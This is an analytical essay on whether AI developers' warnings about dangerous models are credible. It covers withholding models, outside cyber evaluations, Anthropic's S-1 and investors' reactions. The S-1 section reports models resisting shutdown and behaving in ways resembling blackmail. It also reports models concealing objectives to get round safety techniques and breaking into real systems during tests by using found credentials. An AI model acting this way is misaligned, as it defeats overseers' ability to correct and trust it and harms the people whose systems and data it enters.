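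Critics can also compare Anthropic's warnings with its conduct. That same month Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling on developers to pace their progress, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic also said that safety work had taken about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Neither fact shows whether the warnings are sincere, because a developer that wants the whole industry to slow down may still expect that slowing down alone would only lose it customers to rivals.

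Some officials think governments should act whatever the developer's motive. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter from the British politician Darren Jones, who noted that people disagreed over whether they were hearing about the end of humanity or "marketing hype" before a share sale. "Either way," he wrote, "governments must now step in." A developer that exaggerates to impress investors may therefore attract regulation even from people who doubt its claims.

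### Does withholding a model prove anything?

Anthropic announced the capability and also declined to sell the model widely. That sacrifice doesn't prove the claim, because a costly signal has to cost a developer with a weaker model more. Withholding costs that developer less, since its model would have earned less.

In the previous section's example, audiences valued a developer at 100 if they believed it was capable, 60 if they believed it was not, and 80 if they were unsure. Suppose that withholding a model costs a capable developer 15 in lost sales and a weak one 5, and that customers who can buy a model soon find out how good it is. This version leaves out regulation.

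| What the developer does | Capable developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the model | 100 | 60 |
| Withholds it, and audiences believe it is capable | 85 | 95 |
| Withholds it, and audiences are unsure | 65 | 75 |
| Withholds it, and audiences believe it is weak | 45 | 55 |

If audiences took withholding as proof of capability, the weak developer would gain 35 by withholding its model. The capable developer would lose 15, because it could have proved its capability by selling. Audiences who realize that only a weak developer could gain this way will think less of any developer that withholds to impress them. The weak developer then does better by selling too, so in this example nobody withholds a model just to look capable.

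A developer that withholds a good model must therefore have a motive that the example leaves out. It might want to prevent harm, avoid lawsuits or save computing power. If these benefits are worth more than 35 to a capable developer, it withholds the model even when audiences are unsure what to think. But the weak developer then withholds too, because 75 is better than 60, so audiences still learn nothing. A less flattering possibility is that people overestimate withheld models. Even a capable developer could then be worth more than 100 until someone tried its product.

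A shortage of computing power may have been part of Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that Anthropic has since told investors it underestimated how much computing it would need. This fits Richard Whaling's guess that the company could not have served the model to everyone, but does not confirm it. A developer short of computing power gives up less by withholding a large model, because serving it would have left less capacity for its other products. The shortage helps explain the decision without making it a more convincing warning. Withholding would have to cost a weak developer at least 40 to deter it from doing the same, and a shortage at the capable developer doesn't raise that cost.

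Selling to selected partners makes more difference if the partners can judge the model. Suppose their payments reduce the capable developer's loss from 15 to 5, and a weak developer caught bluffing is worth only 40 (the basic 60, less 5 in lost sales and 15 for its damaged reputation). If the partners expose a bluff with probability q, bluffing is worth an average of 95(1 − q) + 40q = 95 − 55q, which is less than 60 once q is above about 64%. The weak developer then has no reason to bluff, and the capable one needs only a small additional motive, worth more than 5, to choose a restricted release over a general one.

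Project Glasswing meets these conditions in part. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the big technology companies have the skill to recognise a poor hacking model, and they could compare it with models they already used. But their commercial interests made them less well placed to expose one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to sell Mythos Preview on their own platforms, and Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic has told investors its deals with all three, and with Broadcom, could attract the attention of antitrust authorities. Security firms also benefit when their customers worry about attacks. The partners' early usage was free, so it was little evidence of what they would pay. Better evidence comes from maintainers with no stake in Anthropic who fixed the flaws reported to them.

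The sacrifice was also short. On 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months of lost sales would be a small loss in exchange for the attention. The two months would also have given defenders time to repair some important software, which was the stated purpose of withholding the model.

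### What outside testers found

Withholding a model proves little, so the case for Anthropic's claims depends on people who could test it. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first results within a week of the announcement. It began with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It averaged five runs per model and allowed up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

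Claude Mythos completed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" challenges, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well. Someone promoting the model and someone doubting its abilities could each cite figures from the same evaluation.

The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. No model had finished the attack before, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average is more informative than the number of complete takeovers because it counts the progress made in every attempt. With ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from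 about 7% to 65%, so GPT-5.5's two successes in ten a few weeks later did not show that it was worse.

In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic was evidently still improving the model while withholding it from the public.

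Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read the April evaluation as support for Anthropic's claims. He also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better when the testers paid for more tokens. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it states how much the testers spent. A developer can make its model look more dangerous by spending more on the demonstration, and anyone comparing two models has to check that the testers spent similar amounts on both.

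The tasks and simulated networks could not show how much the model helped people find unknown flaws in real software. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI compiled all the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The seven-month figure is relative to the pace of past progress, so it does not mean that competitors needed seven months to catch up.

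Epoch AI's conclusion partly supports both sides. The evidence is strongest for the model's ability to assemble complete attacks, which Anthropic had said worried it most, and weaker for the counts of flaws found, which Khlaaf had questioned. Someone who discounted the headline number of flaws but took the working attacks seriously would have judged the April announcement roughly correctly.

OpenAI's claim about Astra faced a harder test. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the AI Security Institute, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute expected it to resist AI models for some time. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended.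 The institute also had not deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find its own attack paths.

GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capabilities but not what a member of the public can do with them.

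The institute said the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Zero Energy resembles the hardened targets in OpenAI's definition, except that it had no defenders and included a head start. The result is weaker evidence for the part of the definition about many real systems. OpenAI's September declaration therefore probably had substance, but outsiders waited nearly three months for this evidence. Ordinary customers could not have checked for themselves in the meantime because the public version had its safeguards on.

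Independent testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. City AM cites a Financial Times report that the AI Security Institute did not get access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. A British government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. If a developer can choose which models outsiders test before release, investors should expect it to offer the ones most likely to confirm its claims.

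### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. A company and the people who sign the statement can be liable if it misleads investors, so its wording is useful to compare with speeches and essays. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and that the S-1 would put a price on it. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

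Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by others, that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (passage printed in full in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The passage acknowledges that some people at Anthropic have this concern, but does not say that the company shares it.

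Anthropic is more direct about how its models behave. It warns of attempts to "resist shutdown" and of behaviour "resembling blackmail", phrases The Straits Times had quoted from a draft in September. It adds that a model's safety is harder to assess when the model recognises a test. Nolan found that Anthropic also admits its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

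These admissions are harder to read as advertising than the claim that a model is too powerful to sell. They suggest capability, but they also reveal that the product has broken into other people's computers during testing and that its developer has difficulty checking it. Outsiders can judge other warnings by whether they describe the developer's own failures, which give customers a reason to hesitate, or only harm that criminals would cause, which is compatible with an excellent product.

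Anthropic also tells investors that its warnings may bring trouble with governments. Its S-1 says its positions on regulation and safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc reports that the possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Lansing quotes an even more relevant sentence, which says regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify stricter demands on Anthropic than on less open competitors.

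That sentence describes events that have already happened, and it is unusually direct evidence that a developer thinks disclosure has raised its regulatory risk. It doesn't indicate by how much. The risk section of an S-1 lists things that might go wrong, so Anthropic had no reason to weigh any goodwill it had gained from regulators against the added risk. Elsewhere in the document, the company says that the market will reward trustworthy AI, but also that the return on its safety spending is unclear.

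Readers disagreed about whether the S-1 was alarming. Mills called its warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with controlling AI as routine. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and also played down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

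Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own public statements. The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's runs to 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's, but many of those words are about matters such as its commitments to buy computing power. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400.

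Farrell and Gibbons's theory of two audiences could explain the S-1's milder tone only if each audience paid attention mainly to one kind of document. Anthropic could want to frighten the public into supporting regulation while reassuring investors, but Farrell and Gibbons's model distinguishes private statements from public ones. Both the S-1 and Amodei's essays are public, so investors can read the essays and regulators can read the S-1. Journalists at Politico and Axios had picked out the passages on political risk by the end of the day Anthropic published them.

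Ordinary legal drafting explains more of it. Shareholders may sue a company that left out a risk which later materialised, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that was too gloomy. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of. They also avoid probabilities and firm predictions, because a figure such as 10% to 25% would invite questions about how the company arrived at it. Mills and Mowshowitz both describe roughly this result, a long list of terrible possibilities in cautious language.

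Legal habits alone would not have led Anthropic to include extinction in its risk factors. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, prepared a prospectus under the same law, and Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors there against Anthropic's 93. Anthropic's earlier warnings probably explain some of the difference, because a company whose chief executive talks openly about the end of humanity would look dishonest if it told investors nothing about it. Lansing suggests that the filing also influenced what Anthropic said in public. When Coxon resigned, Amodei publicly accepted many of his concerns, and Lansing thinks Amodei could hardly have denied them when a draft on file confirmed them.

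This explanation only partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about the passive voice. On computing power, Anthropic writes that "we may be unable to train models that remain competitive", whereas on extinction it writes that concerns "have been raised". Both statements are cautious, but only the first has Anthropic as its subject. Drafting convention does not require that difference, and a wish to reassure investors could account for it. However, Anthropic also says in the S-1 that its own development of advanced models could increase the risk that they cause harm, so it did not consistently avoid naming itself when discussing risk.

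OpenAI's prospectus would be a better test. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's share offering, while Wilson Sonsini worked on Anthropic's. If OpenAI's lawyers also attribute the fear of extinction to unnamed people, the wording is probably a convention. If they state it as the company's own view, Anthropic's wording will look more like a choice.

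## How have investors reacted?

In its S-1, Anthropic presented its warnings to investors who were about to value the company. Economists usually measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares how a price moved around the time of some news with how it would probably have moved without that news.

The researcher works out when investors learned the news and estimates, from an earlier period, how the share normally moves with the market. Subtracting that expected movement from the actual one leaves the abnormal return:

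AR = R − (a + bM)

Here R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's return, a is the share's average daily drift, and b is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. The last step is to check whether the abnormal return is large compared with those on ordinary days.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion issues a warning, and its shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. If the shares have no drift and usually move 1.5 times as far as the market, they should have fallen 3%. The abnormal return is therefore −2%, a loss of $20 billion. If the shares often stray 2% from their expected path for no clear reason, this fall can't be distinguished from their ordinary movement. The warning is a plausible cause if they rarely stray more than 0.5% and no other important news about the company came out that day.

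An event study detects only the effect of news that surprises investors. If investors expect a developer to keep issuing warnings, the next one may not move the price, even if the habit has greatly raised or lowered the developer's value. The method also combines the effects of everything investors learn at the same time, so a researcher could isolate the effect of a warning only if investors already knew the model's abilities.

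Nobody could run such a study on Anthropic in April, because its shares did not trade publicly until 19 November 2026. Before that, private funding rounds, held months apart, set its valuation. Shares in companies that own part of a developer are a poor substitute. If a company worth $2 trillion owns 10% of a developer and a warning changes the developer's value by $50 billion, the owner's shares should move by only 0.25%.

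### From $380 billion to $1.5 trillion

Early in 2026, private investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion. In May, investors in its last private round valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 18 November, Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It sold about 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion.

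News outlets counted Anthropic's shares in different ways. The widely reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, at the sale price of $83 a share, is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others may receive later. It implies about 18 billion shares. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, which made Anthropic worth about $1.76 trillion on the fully diluted basis. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure, probably because it leaves out the shares not yet issued.

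| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | $380 billion | $19 billion annualised at the start of March |
| May | $965 billion | $30 billion annualised in early April |
| 18 November | $1.5 trillion | About $37 billion over the previous 12 months |
| 19 November, close | $1.76 trillion | The same |

The March figure is calculated from the 58% rise Nolan reported for that month. The November figure comes from CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026), a Reuters story that valued the company at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months.

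Anthropic's valuation multiplied by about 2.5 between the early round and May. Revenue grew 58% in March, before the April announcement, and two months at that rate would also have multiplied it by about 2.5 (1.58 × 1.58). Revenue may not have kept growing that fast, but investors could have paid the May price without giving the warnings any weight.

In the table, investors paid 20 times revenue early in the year and 40 times in November, but the two multiples use different measures of revenue. The earlier one uses annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The November one uses total revenue over the past year, including its weaker months. If a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year, it takes in $36 billion during the year, but its annualised revenue at the end is $60 billion. A valuation of 40 times the first number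 is only 24 times the second. If Anthropic grew in a similar way, most of the apparent rise in what investors paid per dollar of revenue comes from the change in measure.

Some of the remaining increase is cash, since any part of the $93.5 billion that went to Anthropic rather than to selling shareholders added directly to the company's value. Anthropic also released new models between May and November, so comparing the two valuations cannot isolate the effect of its warnings.

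Anthropic's share sale shows that a developer can warn of catastrophe and still find buyers. By November, investors had heard Amodei's warnings and could read in the S-1 how Anthropic's models had misbehaved. They still paid more than the planned price range, the day before the market fell. Nobody knows what they would have paid if Anthropic had said nothing about these risks.

The buyers also weren't a cross-section of investors, because Anthropic sold only about 6% of its fully diluted shares and so needed to attract just those who liked the company most. Investors deterred by the warnings could affect the price only by not bidding. Once shares trade freely, pessimists can have more influence by selling, or by borrowing shares to bet on a fall.

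### Falls in other companies' shares

Before November, investors who believed Anthropic's claims could still trade shares in companies that its models might help or hurt. Cybersecurity shares fell on 27 March 2026, after Anthropic's draft posts about Mythos leaked. The official announcement came 11 days after the leak, on 7 April, so a study that starts on that date would miss the first reaction.

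A leak is useful to researchers because the company does not choose when a journalist finds its drafts. It can time an announcement, for example to coincide with good sales figures. But the leak revealed both the model's power and Anthropic's concern about it, so researchers cannot use it to separate investors' reactions to each.

The fall in security companies' share prices suggests that some investors believed the model was powerful enough to change the security business, but it does not show that Anthropic became more valuable. If investors expect customers to switch to Anthropic's products, Anthropic's valuation may rise by much of what the security companies lost. If they expect attackers to use similar models to defeat existing security products, the loss may benefit no company. If they expect several developers to offer the same ability cheaply, customers will keep most of the gain.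 Investors might even value Anthropic less if they expect governments to restrict it.

Some of the companies whose shares fell, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, may benefit from Mythos even if it threatens their industry as a whole, because early access through Project Glasswing could improve their products. A later recovery in their shares could mean that investors had come to expect this benefit, that they no longer believed the claims about Mythos, or that the whole market had risen.

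### How bond prices moved around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) is the most careful study of how markets respond to AI news. It uses government bonds to test whether investors take seriously the idea that AI could transform living standards or threaten human survival. The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

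They chose bonds because a share price depends on two things at once, the profits investors expect and how much they value money in the future. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so changes in its price mostly reflect the second. If P is today's price of a promise to pay $1 in h years, the yearly yield is:

y = P^(−1/h) − 1

A bond's yield falls when investors are willing to pay more for its future payments. If a ten-year bond's yield falls from 4.5% to 4.4%, its price rises by about 1%.

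Andrews and Farboodi used the yields on US Treasury bonds lasting one to 30 years, and on Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation (TIPS), lasting two to 20 years. Their main window covered 30 trading days on each side of a release, and they also tried 15. Developers often released models within weeks of each other, so many windows overlapped. To account for this, they used a regression that models each day's change in yield as the sum of the effects of all the releases near it.

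Bond yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around model releases, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside experts had tried some of the models by then, so information may have leaked, but the early decline could also have another cause.

To judge whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, keeping the same number in each year, and counted how often the fake dates produced changes as large as the real ones. They also ran a stricter test that kept the real dates but shifted the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, to allow for one company's release prompting another's. The p-values below are the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds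 tested.

| Releases | Window on each side | Fake dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 15 days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 30 days | 0.040 | 0.120 |

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, so the evidence for all 30 releases together is moderate over the shorter window and weak over the longer one. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases around which users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13. In the shorter window, yields also moved more when the forecasts moved more. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single release, but dropping certain pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant.

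Yields fell, and they fell most after signs of rapid AI progress. This is surprising because investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone richer, or if they think humanity may not survive. In either case, borrowers should have to offer higher yields.

In the simplest economic model, yields fall when people expect their consumption to grow more slowly, when they save more because they are more uncertain, or when they think an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters) has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that uncertainty explains very little of the fall. The average release would then have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the model assumes that yields move two points for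 every one-point change in growth.

A falling risk of extinction cannot fully explain the changes in bond prices. Neither ordinary Treasury bonds nor inflation-protected ones would be worth anything if humanity went extinct, so a change in that risk alone should move both prices by the same proportion. At longer maturities, they moved by different proportions.

Yields could also have fallen without investors being pessimistic about growth. AI may enrich people who own risky assets while leaving the typical buyer of bonds worse off. Wealthy households may put much of what they gain from AI into safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the US government's finances, which would make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

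The results are even weaker evidence of how investors view danger. Fear of extinction should raise yields, but fear of a disaster that people survive can lower them, because investors then want an asset that will still pay out. A release that made investors worry about both could leave yields unchanged.

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and at Nvidia, whose chips most developers use. Neither moved unusually around releases, except for brief periods early in the window. AI news therefore seems to have affected government bond prices more clearly than the share price of the company most exposed to AI. But share prices are much more volatile than bond yields, so an effect on shares may have been too small to detect.

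The study used release dates, so it measured how investors reacted to the arrival of capabilities. Its sample ends four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A similar study of warnings would need dates on which developers announced dangers without releasing anything, and there are far fewer of those.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay more for shares in AI companies because they fear AI, according to a model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI that increases total output but takes income away from ordinary investors. AI companies do well then, so owning their shares partly compensates investors for the lost income. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, designed the project and wrote the paper's preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

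In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. A dollar is worth more to a poorer household, and given the household's degree of caution in the model, it is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much. AI companies' dividends also rise to about 3.2 times their earlier level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money.

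Ordinary investors cannot insure themselves fully, because they cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not yet exist. So they bid up the AI shares they can buy. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
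| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares because investors must survive to collect on the insurance the shares provide. A warning can therefore raise or lower the price. If it convinces investors that a singularity is twice as likely, with no chance of extinction, AI shares rise from 15.5 to 26.5 times dividends. If it also convinces them that a singularity would have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the shares rise only to 20.5 times dividends. If it raises only their estimate of the chance of extinction, the price falls.

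Anthropic's warnings usually combine the two messages. Amodei says both that AI may soon be enormously powerful and that it may destroy humanity. In Chen's example the first message matters more, but Chen assumes quite severe job losses and very cautious investors. If job losses were milder, AI shares would be less useful as insurance and the premium would be smaller.

Chen offers little evidence that investors think this way. He notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but higher profits could account for much of that. If insurance were a large part of the price, good news about AI progress should raise AI shares, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia. According to the preface, a later result, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. That mistake does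 not affect the prices in the table.

Even if Chen is right, the insurance premium applies to AI companies in general. A warning from Anthropic that made people fear for their jobs could raise its competitors' shares just as much. To increase its value relative to theirs, Anthropic would have to persuade investors that it would be among the winners. The insurance would also be worth less if people expected the government to seize the winners' profits after a singularity.

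### The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September, two months before Anthropic's share sale, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor reported that one of his colleagues then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. These warnings came from staff rather than the company, but investors heard them while Anthropic was preparing the sale.

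Peck (2026) asked investors and analysts about fears of an AI apocalypse in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No" when asked whether investors cared. The question of whether a company might end civilisation did not usually come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were concentrating on revenue. He thought the danger might even help, since companies and governments would have to spend money defending themselves. He also thought the publicity was what a company wants before a share sale.

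Sarma's answer makes some financial sense. An investor who fears extinction gains no protection by selling Anthropic shares to buy shares in a supermarket chain, because both would be worthless. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is roughly 1% a year. If investors took it fully into account, they would value a payment due in five years about 5% less and one due in 20 years about 18% less, whichever company was paying. Anthropic's value would fall more than the supermarket's, because more of its expected profit lies far in the future. But most of the loss would be shared across the market, so someone choosing between shares can largely ignore it.

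Unlike extinction, some dangers would fall on Anthropic in particular, and investors could avoid them by buying something else. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that opinions varied widely and that some investors feared the talk of doom could backfire by encouraging the White House to take part of the company. If the government took a 10% stake without paying for it, shareholders would lose about $97 billion at the May valuation. A one in five chance of that would cost them about $19 billion on average.

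Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was more worried about AI "causing operational or security failures with real financial consequences". He compared such failures to CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which wiped out a large part of the company's market value. On this view, Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into real computer systems should matter more to shareholders than its remarks on extinction, because a similar accident at a large customer could lead to lawsuits and cancelled contracts.

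Four people's answers to a journalist are weak evidence of what investors as a whole believed. Analysts also have a professional reason to talk about risks they can quantify. But the successful share sale two months later is more consistent with their account than with the idea that talk of extinction frightens investors away. It is also consistent with Kedrosky's account, since investors may have thought a government stake possible but unlikely and lowered their bids only slightly.

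### Danger news since the listing

Anthropic went public during a sell-off. On 19 November its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reported that the next day the shares were down more than 11% at one point and the Nasdaq more than 3%. By 23 November the shares had fallen to $87.64.

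At 5:45 the next morning, New York time, Axios published a report that looked like a natural test of how investors would react. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. This was both good and bad news for investors, because Anthropic had models much more powerful than the ones it was selling but might never be able to sell them.

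The shares fell as low as $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91, below the $83 IPO price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The day's loss was 6.5%, or about $100 billion on a fully diluted basis. CP24 first published the Reuters story about the falling shares at 6:27 a.m., 42 minutes after the Axios report, so the timing is consistent with the report having caused the fall.

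Several other things happened at almost the same time. Late on 23 November, a filing had shown that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks running the sale. The banks had also used up their option to buy extra shares, which removed a possible source of support for the price, according to the Reuters story. Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive of Nvidia on 23 November, a few days after resigning. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) quotes an analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who planned to sell his Anthropic shares because he expected Huang to promote free, downloadable competitors to Anthropic's models.

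Three Wall Street firms began covering Anthropic's shares on the day they fell, and all three expected the price to rise to at least $120. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause of the fall "not immediately clear".

Other AI shares fell as well. In early trading, Anthropic was down 9%, compared with 8% for CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computers for AI, and 7% for Nvidia. Anthropic therefore fell only one or two percentage points more than these companies. But it fell seven points more than SpaceX, which had also gone public that year and was down 2%. The estimate of how much of the fall was specific to Anthropic depends heavily on which companies it is compared with.

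The chip and computing companies are also an imperfect comparison for Anthropic. Nvidia had risen about 30% the day before, when Huang returned, and Moadel thought that CoreWeave and Nebius were losing some of their gains from that day. Anthropic had missed the rally, so it had no such gains to lose. Something specific to Anthropic is therefore more likely to have contributed to its fall, but the founders' share sales and the threat from free models are as plausible explanations as the Axios report.

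Anthropic's later share gains make a large, lasting effect from the report look unlikely. On 25 November the shares rose 1% while the Nasdaq fell 0.6% (Deutscher, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, 2026). They gained 11% on the next trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and almost 16% on the trading day after that (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

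| Date | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Unexplained if Anthropic moves with the index | Unexplained if it moves three times as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | +1.0% | −0.6% | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| 27 November | +11.0% | +2.3% | +8.7 points | +4.1 points |
| 30 November | +15.9% | +1.5% | +14.4 points | +11.4 points |

An event study normally uses months of earlier prices to estimate how strongly a share moves with the market. Anthropic had only a few days of prices, so the last two columns use two guesses for this relationship instead. Under either guess, the market's recovery cannot explain most of the rise on 30 November.

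Amodei proposed federal oversight of advanced AI the same day, including compulsory testing, audits and limits on how quickly companies may develop new models (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026)). The shares closed at $106.45, their highest since the listing (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)). The company's fully diluted value rose by more than $260 billion in a day.

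Timing alone does not show that the Axios report caused Anthropic's $100 billion loss on 24 November. A gain more than twice as large coincided with Amodei's call for regulation, but few people would credit the call for it, partly because the shares had already jumped 11% on the previous trading day. The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) says the shares had reached about $121 by 3 December, up 46% in five trading days. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) puts the company's value during trading that day at nearly $2.2 trillion.

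Movements this large make the effect of any single warning very hard to detect. Over the four trading days from 24 to 30 November, the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily returns, a measure of their spread, was about 10 percentage points. A one-day movement usually has to be about two standard deviations from normal to stand out. For Anthropic, that was about 20%, or $300 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A warning could therefore have cost shareholders $100 billion without being statistically detectable.

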